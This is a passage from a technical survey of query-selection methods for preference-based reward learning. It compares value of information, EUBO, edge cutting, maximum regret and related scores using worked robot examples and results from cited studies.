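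Houlsby and colleagues offer a partial remedy within information theory. If the designers can separate the unknowns that matter from those that don't, the system can average over the irrelevant ones and count only information about the rest. The stove query then scores 0 and the speed query keeps its 0.278 bits. But this works only if each irrelevant matter has its own unknown. In the example with three ways of carrying dishes, the robot cannot ignore either weight, because the choice depends on the ratio between them, but it only needs to know whether that ratio is above 3, below 1/3 or in between.

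Many household robots fall between these extremes, since their designers know the usual jobs but not every future one. If the jobs are separate and their payoffs add up, a query's total value is the sum of its values for each job, weighted by how often the job occurs. Even a rough estimate of those frequencies can then be more useful than entropy. A designer who thinks that between 5% and 20% of trips will pass the stove can conclude that the stove question is worth at most 0.1 per trip, a third of the value of the speed question. Information gain is easier to defend when the designers cannot make a rough estimate.

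## How is value of information computed, and why is it often replaced?

If designers know which decisions a robot will face, they can score its queries by value of information directly. With a linear reward and a sample of weight vectors from the posterior, the calculation is:

1. Average the sampled vectors, plan the best behaviour for that average, and record its reward. This is the best the robot can expect now.
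2. Take one candidate query and one possible answer. Give each sampled vector a share in proportion to the probability of that answer under the choice model. The average of these probabilities is the forecast for the answer.
3. Average the vectors again, using the new shares.
4. Plan the best behaviour for the new average and record its reward.
5. Do the same for the other answers. Multiply each reward by the forecast for its answer, add up the products, and subtract the reward from step 1.
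6. Score every candidate query in this way and ask the one with the highest score.

Because the reward is linear, each answer needs only one planning call, however many vectors the sample contains. But choosing one question from a pool of 500,000 pairs still takes a million calls, two per pair. At a tenth of a second per call, the person would wait about 28 hours, whereas volume removal and information gain need no planning.

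Planning takes most of the computation, so the total depends on the kind of decision. In a catalogue of 1,000 items, planning means scoring each item and taking the highest. A million such calls require a billion short sums, which an ordinary computer can finish in seconds. A robot can get a similar saving by planning in advance for each of, say, 100 sampled vectors and then choosing only among those 100 behaviours. However, this list may omit a good compromise that isn't the best behaviour for any one vector. For example, if every owner prefers either fast or slow but rates a medium speed at 0.8, the list contains only "fast" and "slow", and the computed value of the speed query is 0.3 when its true value is zero. Adding the best behaviour for the average weights, which step 1 already finds, fixes this case.

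### Looking only where the decision could change

An early system, described in *Making Rational Decisions using Adaptive Utility Elicitation* (Chajewska, Koller and Parr, 2000), instead reduced the number of questions it had to score. The paper studied prenatal testing, where the available tests for Down's syndrome carried a risk of miscarriage and the best choice depended heavily on how a woman felt about each outcome. The model had 108 possible outcomes, far too many to ask about one by one.

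Each question offered a choice between one outcome for certain and a gamble between the best and worst outcomes. If the gamble gives the best outcome with probability s, the answer shows whether the woman's utility for the certain outcome, on a scale from 0 to 1, is above or below s. Since s can be any number in that range, there are infinitely many possible questions.

Chajewska and colleagues proved that only a few values of s need checking. If the utilities of the outcomes are independent, a strategy's expected utility is a straight line plotted against the utility of one outcome. The best strategy changes only where two lines cross, and the most valuable s is always at such a crossing. With any other s, some women would fall on the side of the cut whose strategy suits them less well. If n strategies are each best for some value of that utility, there are at most 2n − 1 values of s to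 check, and n is never more than the number of nodes in the decision tree.

They tested the system on utilities collected from 51 pregnant women, fitting the prior to four fifths of them and testing on the rest. The system stopped asking questions once the expected loss fell below a threshold. With the looser of two thresholds, it asked 2.3 to 3.9 questions on average, depending on the mother's age, and the average loss was 0.01 to 0.04. With the stricter one, it asked 5.9 to 9.0 questions on average, and the average loss was 0.001 to 0.015.

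The questions were also fairly easy. People find these gambles hardest when s is close to their true utility, and the average distance between the two was 0.41 for the system's first question and 0.13 by the third. However, the system treated every answer as a hard limit, so one mistake could permanently rule out a woman's true preferences.

### The best shortlist is also the best question

A robot comparing whole behaviours has no single number like s to search over. Viappiani and Boutilier (2010), in *Optimal Bayesian Recommendation Sets and Myopically Optimal Choice Query Sets*, found a different shortcut by comparing two uses of the same set of options. A shop can show a customer a shortlist to buy from, or it can ask which option the customer prefers and then recommend anything in the catalogue. The two uses have these values:

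shortlist value = Σₓ P(x picked) · E[R(x) | x picked]

query value = Σₓ P(x picked) · max_b E[R(b) | x picked]

The value of information is the query value minus the best expected reward the shop can get without asking. The query value is never below the shortlist value, because the shop can always recommend the item the customer picked.

One might expect a good shortlist to make a poor question, since it contains only things the customer probably likes. But if people never make mistakes, the best shortlist of a given size is also the best question of that size. For pairs, the proof goes as follows:

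1. Take any pair, A and B. Let A′ be the best recommendation after the answer A, and B′ the best after the answer B.
2. A shop that asks about A and B gives A′ to some customers and B′ to the others.
3. If the shop offers A′ and B′ as a shortlist instead, every customer can take the item they would have been given, or the other one if they like it better. The new pair's shortlist value is therefore at least the old pair's query value.
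4. So no question is worth more than the best shortlist. The best shortlist is worth at least as much when used as a question, which makes it the best question too.

The three ways of carrying dishes show the result at work. If the robot asks nothing, it expects 0.955 from the balanced one.

| Pair | Shortlist value | Query value | Value of information | Information gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
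| Fast and careful | 0.900 | 0.955 | 0 | 1 |
| Fast and balanced | 0.981 | 0.981 | 0.026 | 0.73 |
| Careful and balanced | 0.981 | 0.981 | 0.026 | 0.73 |

The most informative pair is the worst shortlist, because it leaves out the option that suits most owners.

The longer version of the work, *On the Equivalence of Optimal Recommendation Sets and Myopically Optimal Query Sets* (Viappiani and Boutilier, 2020), covers the case where people make mistakes. If every option except the best has the same small chance of being picked, the result still holds, but for sets of *at most* a given size. This change is needed because adding an option can now make a set worse, since somebody may pick it by accident.

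Under the Bradley–Terry model the result is only approximate. When two rewards differ by z, the expected loss from mistakes is z/(1 + exp(βz)), which is z times the probability of picking the worse option. This loss is small when the gap is small, because a mistake loses little reward, and when the gap is large, because mistakes are rare. It peaks at 0.279/β, when the gap is about 1.28/β and the person is wrong 22% of the time. So if the best shortlist for a person who never errs is used as a question for someone who makes these mistakes, it is at most 0.279/β worse than the best question would be with perfect answers.

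For the robot that only chooses between fast and slow, β is 1.39, so this limit is 0.201. A perfect answer would give the robot a payoff of 1, so the real answer must give it at least 0.799. The actual payoff is 0.8.

The equivalence also leads to faster searches. In the error-free case, adding options to a shortlist has diminishing returns, so a system can start with the best single item and then add whichever item helps most. Choosing a pair from a catalogue of 1,000 this way takes about 2,000 evaluations, compared with 499,500 to check every pair. Viappiani and Boutilier also turned the first step of the proof into a search method called *query iteration*. It replaces each option in a query with the best recommendation if the user picks that option, and repeats until nothing changes. With pairs, each round takes two planning calls. In their experiments, it found near-optimal sets faster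 than the other methods, but it isn't guaranteed to find them. If it starts with *fast* and *careful*, the best recommendation after either answer is *balanced*, so the search ends with only one option and there is no question to ask.

### Removing the planning step

Both ideas assume a way of computing the shortlist value quickly. Lin, Astudillo and colleagues (2022), in *Preference Exploration for Efficient Bayesian Optimization with Multiple Outcomes*, used the error-free version as a score in its own right and named it the *expected utility of the best option*, or EUBO:

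EUBO(A, B) = E[max(R(A), R(B))]

They were working on *Bayesian optimisation*, the search for a good design when each test is slow or expensive. For example, an engineer might compare the predicted results of two car designs, and the answers help to choose which designs to build and test. *qEUBO* (Astudillo, Lin and colleagues, 2023) extended the score to questions with q options.

The larger of two numbers is their average plus half the distance between them. EUBO is therefore the average expected reward of the two options plus half the expected gap between their rewards. It favours pairs in which both options are probably good and one is probably much better than the other. Choosing between them is usually easy, even though the score contains no choice model. Showing good options may also address the complaint that questions chosen by information gain keep presenting mediocre behaviours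 after the robot has learned what the person likes.

To estimate EUBO from a sample, the system computes both rewards under each weight vector, keeps the higher one and averages the results. With 500,000 pairs and 100 vectors, that means taking 50 million maxima, which is no more work than the proxies require. If the rewards follow a Gaussian process, there is an exact formula:

EUBO(A, B) = μ_A Φ(μ/√g) + μ_B Φ(−μ/√g) + √g φ(μ/√g)

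Here μ_A and μ_B are the expected rewards, μ is their difference, g is the variance of the reward gap, and Φ and φ are the standard normal cumulative distribution and density functions.

When answers contain no errors, the pair with the highest EUBO also has the highest value of information. If answers follow the Bradley–Terry model, the value of information of the query with the highest EUBO can fall short of the maximum by up to 0.279/β with two options and about 0.60/β with four. In simulations, however, Astudillo and colleagues reached the same regret in fewer queries by offering four options instead of two.

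The equivalence holds only if the system can ask about the same behaviours it will later choose from, a condition that matters more for robots than for shops. A robot does not meet it if it learns from clips of one kitchen and works in another, or if its pool of random movements contains nothing worth doing. EUBO would then find the best pair in the pool, which may have little to do with the decision. Such a robot needs the full calculation, with a planning call for each answer.

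### Direct comparisons with information gain

Lin and colleagues compared EUBO with BALD, the form of information gain that uses the entropy of the answers. Their simulated engineers judged designs on four main test problems, including vehicle safety and the layout of a car's cab, and picked the worse option 10% of the time. When the questions compared only outcomes that real designs could plausibly achieve, EUBO did at least as well as every other method and BALD was close behind. When EUBO could also select unachievable combinations of outcomes, it selected them too often and did worse. In these tests, restricting the questions to achievable outcomes seems to have mattered more than the choice between EUBO and BALD.

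The evidence in *qEUBO* is more favourable to value of information. The paper compares qEUBO with other methods, including the information-based MPES, which maximises information about which option is best instead of information about the whole reward. Each method was tested on six simulated problems, with 150 questions per problem after some initial random ones. Three problems used standard mathematical functions. The other three drew on realistic data and covered people's preferences among 100 kinds of sushi, their judgements of which animation looked more like fire, and a car cab. With two options per question, qEUBO had the lowest regret on every problem except the car cab.

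qEUBO was also faster than MPES. It took 7.2 to 12.4 seconds on average to choose a question, depending on the problem, while MPES took 12.7 to 24.8 seconds. On the sushi problem, the times were 7.5 and 23.9 seconds. MPES has to approximate a difficult integral over the possible locations of the best option. The usual argument that information measures save computation therefore doesn't apply to MPES, although it still holds for plain information gain about reward weights.

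Both sets of experiments used simulated answers with roughly the kind of noise the methods assumed. They show that EUBO finds good decisions efficiently under those conditions, but they don't show whether people would give it equally useful answers.

### A car that asks while driving

Robotics researchers have used value of information when the robot has only a few actions to choose from. In *Active Reward Learning from Online Preferences*, a simulated car on a crowded highway can change lane in either direction, speed up, slow down or carry on, so there are only ten pairs of actions to compare. The researchers trained the car beforehand on many sets of preferences, which gave it an estimate of each action's long-run reward under each set. Planning after an answer therefore only requires averaging these estimates for each of the five actions and choosing the action with the highest average.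 The car asks a question only when the best question's value exceeds a threshold.

The paper's text describes the calculation correctly, but its formula is wrong. The formula finds the best action for each possible set of preferences and then averages the rewards, as if the car would know the owner's preferences before acting. Averaged over the possible answers, this quantity doesn't change after a question, so the formula gives every question a value of zero. The correct calculation averages each action's reward over the possible preferences and then picks the action with the highest average. The car in the experiments asked sensible questions, so the software presumably followed the text.

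Twenty-two people tried the method and two alternatives. One alternative made queries at random moments, and the other made them when the reward of its best action was very uncertain.

| Measure | Value of information | Uncertainty | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions asked | 8.2 | 10.3 | 8.8 |
| Repeated questions | 0 | 8.5 | 1.0 |
| Difference from preferred speed | 7.9% | 14.7% | 11.3% |
| "Asked at the important decision points" (1–7) | 5.3 | 4.0 | 4.2 |

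The uncertainty method kept asking the same question in consecutive steps, presumably because the answer did little to reduce the uncertainty that had triggered the question. Participants rated value of information higher than random timing on all five survey items, but significantly higher than the uncertainty method only on the item in the table. The study supports using value of information to decide when to interrupt, but it did not include information gain, so it doesn't show which of the two scores picks better questions.

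*Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization*, a more recent robotics paper, cites this study but does not use its score. It deals with devices such as exoskeletons, where the system must learn both what the wearer wants and how the wearer's body will respond to each setting. For each candidate setting, the method works through the possible results and answers, updates both models, and measures how much uncertainty would remain about a set of unresolved comparisons. Like value of information, this method looks one step ahead, but it measures uncertainty instead of reward.

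In simulation, the method needed 413 queries to reduce errors in predicting the wearer's preferences to 10%, compared with 563 for information gain and 958 for random queries. When the task was to choose the best setting from one fixed range, the method did only about as well as information gain after 1,000 queries. It did better when the researchers reused the learned model under 210 different sets of restrictions on the controls.

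### When one answer is worth nothing

Another objection to value of information, besides computation, is that the one-step version misses gains that take several answers to appear. This can happen from the first question.

Suppose the dish-carrying robot can also move at a medium speed that always gives a reward of 0.85. One answer about speed is right 80% of the time, so following it gives an expected reward of 0.8. The robot therefore still chooses medium speed, and the answer has a value of zero.

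Two answers have a 68% chance of agreeing. If they agree, the robot is 94% sure of the preference and follows it. If they disagree, it chooses medium. Its expected payoff is 0.64 + 0.32 × 0.85 = 0.912, so the two answers together are worth 0.062.

| Answers about speed | Expected payoff | Total value | Total information (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.850 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 0.850 | 0 | 0.278 |
| 2 | 0.912 | 0.062 | 0.461 |
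| 3 | 0.920 | 0.070 | 0.594 |
| 4 | 0.950 | 0.100 | 0.691 |

Each answer adds some information, a little less than the one before. The value increases in jumps, because the robot gains only when the evidence is strong enough to make it give up the safe choice.

A robot that looks one question ahead never reaches that point. Comparing medium with fast or slow has no one-step value either, so every query scores zero, and a question about speed ranks no higher than a pair of identical clips. If the robot stops when no query has a positive value, it ends with 0.85. Information gain does count the progress made by a first answer about speed. A robot using it would still ask the reliable question about the stove first, but it would then ask about speed.

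EUBO also avoids the problem, because it scores pairs as if people made no mistakes. Fast and slow together have a EUBO of 1, since one of them is always right, while fast and medium have only 0.925. The robot therefore asks about speed even though the first noisy answer cannot change its decision. The guarantee on EUBO doesn't help here, because the guaranteed payoff is only 0.799, less than the robot would get without asking. However, Astudillo and colleagues proved that, with finitely many behaviours and some conditions on the noise, asking about the pair with the highest EUBO makes expected regret fall to zero faster than 1/n, where n is the number of questions. Under the Bradley–Terry model, it is enough that the reward gaps between behaviours all lie between two fixed positive limits, as they do for the three speeds.

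The full remedy is to plan the whole sequence of questions. Boutilier's *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems* (2002) treats preference elicitation as a *partially observable Markov decision process*, a standard model for planning when each action may reveal something about a hidden state. But the computation grows quickly with each question planned ahead. Looking two questions ahead in a pool of 500,000 pairs would take a trillion planning calls. Chajewska and colleagues call the full multi-step value intractable, and Lin and colleagues say existing methods for this sort of lookahead take several minutes per question in their setting.

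A partial remedy that needs less computation is to score each question as if the person would answer it twice. The only possible outcomes are then two votes for A, two for B, or one for each. In the example, this gives the speed question its score of 0.062. The method would miss cases where two different questions are valuable only in combination.

One-step value can be too high as well as too low. The driving study notes that its method is too pessimistic about the future because it assumes the car will ask nothing more on the trip. The method is also too optimistic because it assumes the car will know the owner's preferences at later decisions. The study argues that these errors may partly cancel, because the car is most overconfident about situations in which it would later have good reason to ask.

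### When the extra computation pays for itself

A slower method saves a person time only if it removes enough questions. Suppose answering takes 15 seconds and information gain needs one second to choose each question. Fifteen questions then take four minutes. If value of information achieved the same result with ten questions, it could take up to nine seconds to choose each one without making the session longer. The 7 to 12 seconds that qEUBO needed would roughly break even.

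Physical trials allow much more time for computation. The exoskeleton study assumes two minutes per query, so the 150 queries its method saved over information gain would have taken five hours of a person's time. The method could compute for an extra 43 seconds per query and still finish sooner than information gain.

Astudillo and colleagues suggest reducing the wait between questions by preparing the next question for each possible answer while the person is still thinking. This doubles the computation for a two-option question but can remove much of the delay. Choosing questions in batches also reduces the wait, but *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences* notes that larger batches need more questions, because the later ones are chosen without the earlier answers.

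The number of questions that value of information saves depends mostly on how many informative questions are irrelevant to the robot's decision. If nearly every question the robot could ask bears on that decision, value of information and information gain will often choose similar questions, and the benefit may be as small as EUBO's lead over BALD. In the session with ten irrelevant traits, by contrast, value of information would avoid ten wasted questions, which would justify a great deal of planning.

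## Can an information measure be aimed at the decision?

Value of information measures how much an answer is expected to improve the decision, but computing it requires new planning for every possible answer. Plain information gain avoids this planning but also counts uncertainty that no decision depends on. Researchers have tried to combine the advantages of both by measuring uncertainty about something closer to the decision than the full set of reward weights.

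The formula barely changes. If T is any unknown quantity that the reward weights determine, the information that a query gives about T is

IG_T(Q) = H(T) − Σₐ P(a) · H(T | a)

Plain information gain takes T to be the weights themselves. The obvious alternative is to take T to be the best behaviour. In the example with three ways of carrying dishes, the fast movement is best for 20% of owners, the careful one for another 20% and the balanced one for the remaining 59%. If owners never make mistakes, asking them to compare fast with careful gives 1 bit about the weights but only 0.41 bits about the best behaviour, because the owners for whom balanced is best split evenly between the two answers. Comparing fast with balanced gives 0.73 bits about the weights and the same about the best behaviour, because the answer shows exactly whether fast is best. The second question therefore ranks first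 when T is the best behaviour, as it does under value of information.

*Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (Lindner, Turchetta and colleagues, 2021) gives two reasons not to use this measure directly. A robot has far too many possible *policies* (rules for choosing an action in every situation) for the system to keep a probability for each. The entropy of the best policy also does not depend on how much better one policy is than another, so the system may ask questions to choose between two that are almost equally good.

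### Cutting edges between decisions

An older approach groups hypotheses that call for the same decision and asks questions until only one group is left. Golovin, Krause and Ray (2010), in *Near-Optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Noisy Observations*, show how badly volume removal can do at this task even when answers are perfectly reliable. Suppose there are 100 equally likely types of owner, and only one of them, who has arthritis, needs the dishes on a low shelf. Each type has a question that reveals whether the owner belongs to it. All 100 questions remove the same expected volume and give the same information about the owner's type. A system that breaks the ties unluckily needs about 50 questions on average, although the arthritis question alone would determine where the dishes should go.

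Their solution, *equivalence class edge cutting*, draws a line, or *edge*, between every two hypotheses that call for different decisions. The weight of an edge is the product of the two hypotheses' probabilities. An answer cuts an edge if it rules out the hypothesis at either end, and the system asks the question expected to cut the most total weight. In the shelf example, 99 edges join the owner with arthritis to everyone else. The arthritis question cuts all 99 whatever the answer, while any other question cuts about two on average.

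A simpler alternative would be to choose the question that gives the most information about which group the owner is in. Golovin and colleagues prove that, with n hypotheses, both this method and one-step value of information can take on the order of n/log n times as many questions as the best plan. This can happen when questions are useful only in combination. Suppose the right way to turn the mug handles depends on which hand the owner uses and which side of the cupboard they stand on, so that changing either one reverses the answer, and that all four kinds of owner are equally likely. Learning one of these facts leaves both handle directions equally likely, so each question alone has no value and gives no information about the decision. Under edge cutting, the first question still counts as progress, because either question cuts three of the four edges.

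However, the score can give a useless question the same credit as half of a useful pair. When the dish-carrying robot only has to choose a speed, there are again four edges, and the question about the stove also cuts three of them. It rules out two owners and removes every edge attached to either of them, yet the robot is no closer to knowing the right speed. A perfectly reliable question about speed would score higher because it would cut all four edges. The stove question still earns credit because the score, like volume removal, counts lost probability without rescaling what is left.

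In return, the system gets a guarantee about decisions. The weight of the cut edges has the property of diminishing returns that earlier gave volume removal its guarantee. Greedy selection therefore needs, on average, at most

2 ln(1/p_min) + 1

times as many questions as the best adaptive plan, where p_min is the probability of the least likely hypothesis. With 100 equally likely hypotheses, the factor is 10.2. The count runs until every remaining hypothesis calls for the same decision, so a system cannot satisfy this guarantee by asking about identical clips. Scoring a question takes time proportional to the number of hypotheses, about the same as for information gain.

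Noisy answers weaken the result. In the Bradley–Terry model, no answer ever rules out a hypothesis. *Near-optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Correlated and Noisy Tests* (2016) points out that some edges can then survive even if the system runs every test. Golovin and colleagues avoid this by treating each possible complete set of answers as a hypothesis and grouping the sets by the decision they would lead to. But if ten two-answer questions are available and any pattern of answers is possible, there are 1,024 patterns, and the least likely has a probability of at most 1/1,024. The factor in the guarantee is then at least 14.9, while a system that asked all ten questions would never use more than ten times the minimum. The same problem arises with any number of two-answer questions, so the stated guarantee is of little use for ordinary preference queries.

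For noisy problems, Golovin and colleagues also propose a faster score, EffECXtive:

Σₐ P(a) Σᵢ P(i | a)² − Σᵢ P(i)²

Here i indexes the decisions or theories the system must choose between. This version uses rescaled probabilities, so irrelevant questions score zero. For the dish-carrying robot, the stove question and the identical clips both score 0, and the noisy speed question scores 0.8² + 0.2² − 0.5 = 0.18.

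They tested the score on the economics problem of finding which of four theories best describes how a person chooses between gambles. With 1,000 simulated people, EffECXtive identified the right theory more often than information gain did, and information gain beat random questions. Volume removal and one-step value of information did worse than random questions. When the theories' parameters were also uncertain, information gain did slightly better than EffECXtive. Eleven real people then answered 30 questions each, all chosen by EffECXtive. Expected value best described seven of them, prospect theory two, and the other two theories one each. This part of the study shows that the method runs in real time but does not compare it with other ways of choosing questions.

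Separate groups also make the problem harder than it needs to be. An owner's direction runs from 0° (only speed matters) to 90° (only clearance matters). The fast movement is best below 18.4°, and the balanced one is best just above. But if a loss of up to 5% of the reward is acceptable, either movement will do for anyone between 15° and 22°, so there is no need to ask which side of 18.4° they are on. Javdani, Chen and colleagues (*Near Optimal Bayesian Active Learning for Decision Making*, 2014) therefore let the decision regions overlap and try to bring all the remaining hypotheses into any one region as quickly as possible.

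Edges between pairs are no longer enough, because each pair among three hypotheses can share an acceptable decision even when no single decision suits all three. Javdani and colleagues therefore use *hyperedges*, which can join more than two hypotheses. They prove that their algorithm is competitive with the best possible plan and demonstrate it on learning from comparisons and on a robot arm that locates objects.

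### Maximum regret

With overlapping regions, a loss is either acceptable or not. Wilde, Kulić and Smith (2020), in *Active Preference Learning using Maximum Regret*, use the size of the loss. Their method considers only behaviours that are best for some set of weights. For two candidate weight vectors w and w′, with best behaviours b and b′, the score is

P(w) · P(w′) · [r(b, w′) + r(b′, w)]

where r(b, w′) is the regret of using b when w′ is correct, as a share of the best possible reward. (For tasks with costs instead of rewards, they use the ratio of the two costs.) The system shows the person the two behaviours with the highest score, which are the ones that would be the most costly to confuse, given how probable the two weight vectors are.

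The score does not use entropy or a prediction of the answer. For the three ways of carrying dishes, the method first compares fast with careful, because each is useless to an owner who cares only about the other's feature. If the owner picks fast, the method next compares fast with balanced, and the answer determines the best movement. Every remaining weight vector then has the same best behaviour, so every pair scores zero. Under plain information gain, some questions would still be worth a full bit.

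The system must find the best path for each sampled weight vector, but it can do this before the session. In the driving tests, Wilde and colleagues sampled 200 vectors, which gives 19,900 distinct pairs to score. The method picks the highest-scoring pair of vectors without adding up the probabilities of vectors that share a best path. As a result, a path that suits 59% of owners can count for no more than one that suits 1%.

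Wilde and colleagues compared the method with Bıyık and colleagues' information gain in three simulations. They repeated every test 200 times, and each simulated user answered ten questions. They measured *path error*, how much worse the learned path is than the best path under the user's true weights.

- In Driver, which has four features, the result was close to a tie. Maximum regret had a lower path error from the second to the eighth question, and information gain was slightly ahead after the last two. Information gain learned the weights more accurately throughout.
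- Extended Driver added features such as acceleration and minimum speed. Information gain made little progress after six questions and ended with a median path error of about 5%, with a quarter of the runs considerably worse. With maximum regret, the mean and median were close to zero by the eighth question.
- In Mobile, a robot crossed a building with 18 areas that the user wanted it to use or avoid. Maximum regret found the best path in nearly every run after five questions. Information gain reached a median error of zero after eight, but its mean error was still about 15%.

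In Mobile, the two methods learned the weights equally badly, so the difference in their paths came from learning different things about the weights. Both chose questions from the same small set of optimal paths, so the difference came from how they scored the questions, not from which questions were available. In Driver, information gain chose from 500,000 random pairs, but Wilde and colleagues report that giving it the optimal paths did not change its results.

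Maximum regret also produced easier questions, although its formula has no term for ease. Two paths with high mutual regret have very different rewards, so people can usually tell which is better. In Driver, the simulated users gave the right answer with an average probability of 0.94, compared with 0.84 for information gain. The figures were 0.96 and 0.92 in Extended Driver, and 0.99 for both methods in Mobile. Real people might find the paths harder to compare than the choice model predicts, and Wilde and colleagues say the next step is a user study.

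They also tested whether path error or weight error better predicts how a robot will behave in new situations. For 40 simulated users, they generated 200 estimates of each user's weights, measured both errors in the original driving scene, and then moved the other car to create five new scenes. Path error in the new scenes had a correlation of 0.92 with path error in the original scene and 0.28 with weight error. In Extended Driver, the correlations were 0.80 and 0.27.

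In Mobile, neither error predicted anything. Each of its features describes one area of the building, so a robot that learns which areas to use on one trip learns little about the areas another trip would cross. Driving features such as speed matter in every scene. Aiming questions at one decision should therefore help with later decisions only if they depend on the same features.

### The gap between two good policies

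Lindner and colleagues return to information gain, but make T the difference in *return* (total reward) between two policies that might each be the best. Their method, Information Directed Reward Learning, first samples rewards from the posterior and finds a good policy for each, which gives a short list of candidates. It then works in two steps:

1. Choose the two candidates, π₁ and π₂, whose difference in return, G(π₁) − G(π₂), is the most uncertain.
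2. Ask the query that gives the most information about this difference.

In their opening example, a robot can collect food for someone but has time for only four moves. Either of two routes might be best. Both pass the cherry and neither reaches the pear, so the robot only needs to ask about the apple and the corn. A method that tries to learn the whole reward would ask about all four foods.

If the reward follows a Gaussian process and people give numerical ratings, both steps reduce to comparing variances. The system picks the two policies whose difference has the largest variance, then the query that would leave the smallest variance. Because the remaining variance does not depend on the answer, the system can compute it exactly before asking.

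Relying on variance is also the method's weakness, because the variance can be high even when the better policy is almost certain. Suppose policies A and B have equal expected returns, and the gap between them has a standard deviation of 1. Policy C's expected return is 6 points below A's, with a standard deviation of 3 for that gap. Step 1 selects A and C, although there is a 98% probability that A is better. Learning the gap between A and C exactly would be worth only 0.025, compared with 0.40 for the gap between A and B. Sampling the candidates from the posterior reduces this problem, because a policy that is unlikely to be the best is unlikely to be sampled.

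In the Driver simulation, the method beat plain information gain only by a small margin, which is in line with Wilde and colleagues' near tie. The difference was much larger in two corridors where a simulated robot had to move forward and stop at a goal. A simulated expert rated short clips of the robot. The table shows the regret after 20 ratings:

| Method | Swimmer | Ant |
|---|---|---|
| Random questions | 11.8 | 15 |
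| Information gain about the reward | 13.3 | 17.2 |
| Return differences, candidates updated 20 times | 2.4 | 2.2 |
| Return differences, candidates updated 4 times | 2.8 | 5 |
| Return differences, candidates updated once | 7.6 | 12 |

Plain information gain did slightly worse than random questions. Both methods spread their questions over the whole corridor, so many answers did not help improve the policy. The new method's questions started with clips near the starting point, where the early policies stayed, and moved beyond it as the policies improved. This method found much better policies without necessarily learning a more accurate reward overall.

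The improvement took a lot of computation. With full updates, a run took about 40 hours, compared with two or three for the alternatives. Updating the candidates only once cut this to about 20 hours for the swimmer and 10 for the ant, and regret was still lower than with any other method.

Lindner and colleagues also built a neural network version and tested it on eight simulated movement tasks, with 1,400 comparisons in each. It learned faster than information gain on average, but did worse than random questions on a few tasks. Some of its advantage came from being able to also ask about clips of the candidate policies' movements. Every answer in the study was simulated. They add that a method designed to find a good policy for one environment may not be the best way to learn a reward for use in others.

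### Agreement between possible rewards

*A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning* leaves the choice of target to the designer. The designer supplies a function f(w, w′) that measures how well two rewards agree in the respects that matter, for instance whether they rank the same behaviours in the same order. Ideally, the system would ask whatever brings its learned reward into the closest agreement with the true one. It does not know the true reward, so it uses a second draw from its own posterior in its place. The derivation is short:

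1. After answer a, the expected agreement is the average of f(w, w′) over two independent draws from the updated posterior.
2. By Bayes' rule, the updated probability of w is P(w) · P(a | w) / P(a), and the same holds for w′.
3. The score averages the result of step 1 over the answers, weighting each by P(a). This cancels one of the two divisions by P(a) and leaves

score(Q) = Σₐ E[P(a | w) · P(a | w′) · f(w, w′)] / P(a)

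where E is the average over pairs drawn from the current posterior. The system therefore needs only one sample of weights for each round and no new posteriors. With 100 sampled vectors, it computes f for 10,000 ordered pairs once, and then reuses the results for every query. Scoring 500,000 two-option queries takes about 10 billion products, roughly a hundred times the work of information gain, but no planning unless f itself requires it. The paper sees this as an advantage over maximum regret, which always needs the best behaviour for each reward.

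For the dish-carrying robot, let f be 1 if two owners want the same speed and 0 if they don't. The score is then the chance that two owners drawn from the updated posterior want the same speed. That chance is 0.5 after a question about the stove and 0.68 after a question about speed. EffECXtive gives the same gain of 0.18, because the sum of squared probabilities in its formula is the chance that two draws match.

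A designer could come close to value of information by setting f(w, w′) to the reward, under w′, of the behaviour that is best for w. The score would still differ from value of information because it assumes the robot acts on a random draw of w. After the answer "fast", such a robot would go fast only 80% of the time and match its owner 68% of the time, whereas a robot that always goes fast would match its owner 80% of the time. The score would also leave out any compromise, such as a medium speed, that is not the best for any single owner.

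The paper tests three versions of f:

- *Log-likelihood* takes a set of comparisons and measures how probable each reward makes the answers that the other reward implies.
- *EPIC distance*, with its sign reversed, measures how different two rewards are after removing differences, such as a change of scale, that cannot affect the best policy.
- *ρ-projection* turns each reward into a list of choice probabilities for a fixed set of behaviours, exp R(bᵢ) / Σⱼ exp R(bⱼ), and measures the distance between the two lists, again with its sign reversed.

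The designer can take the comparisons and behaviours from the setting where the robot will work, even if the person answers questions about another setting. This choice builds the designer's knowledge of future decisions into the score.

The paper also presents information gain as a special case, with f equal to log P(w | answers so far). The algebra is correct, since the terms in w′ cancel and leave the negative expected entropy of the posterior. But this f does not depend on w′ and changes with every answer, so it does not measure agreement between two rewards. With any fixed f, the expected agreement is a quadratic function of the posterior probabilities, and entropy is not quadratic. The framework therefore contains information gain only if f may depend on the posterior.

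The paper's guarantee depends on a similar condition. Greedy selection achieves at least 63% of the best possible improvement if expected agreement has diminishing returns, but returns don't always diminish. In the mug-handle example, the first answer leaves the chance of agreement at 0.5 and the second raises it to 1, so the second question is worth more than the first.

Scores for the three ways of carrying dishes show how much depends on the target. Owners again make no mistakes, and the two questions are those from the start of the section:

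| Score | Fast or careful? | Fast or balanced? |
|---|---|---|
| Information about the weights (bits) | 1 | 0.73 |
| Information about the fast–careful reward gap (bits) | 1 | 0.73 |
| Share of edges cut | 79% | 66% |
| Highest mutual regret | 2 | 0.92 |
| Information about the best behaviour (bits) | 0.41 | 0.73 |
| Gain in agreement about the best behaviour | 0.08 | 0.26 |
| Value of information | 0 | 0.026 |

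Starting with "fast or balanced?" identifies the best movement after 1.8 questions on average, because one time in five the first answer is enough. Starting with "fast or careful?" always takes two. Choosing by any of the scores in the first four rows means starting with "fast or careful?", which takes a fifth of a question longer on average. Information about the reward gap scores the same as information about the weights because, in this example, the weights can be worked out from the exact gap.

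In the paper's experiments, simulated users answered questions in one setting, and the researchers checked the learned reward in another. The users picked the better option about 95% of the time.

The synthetic test described each behaviour by 15 features, 10 of which had a different distribution in the new setting. Over 50 runs, log-likelihood and ρ-projection beat information gain on both measures of agreement, and each did best on its own measure.

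In the second test, a robot arm had to learn where a patient wanted the spoon. The questions showed a Sawyer arm, but the reward was for a different model, a Jaco. All three versions of f beat information gain on all three measures.

The third test used Reddit comments. The queries were about comments from a veterinary advice forum, and the learned preferences were then tested on comments from a philosophy forum. The comments were real, but the readers were simulated with 50 random sets of weights on features such as readability, sentiment and relevance to the original post. Log-likelihood and ρ-projection again beat information gain. Log-likelihood eventually beat ρ-projection even on the measure that ρ-projection uses as f, so using the measure of success as f does not always give the best result.

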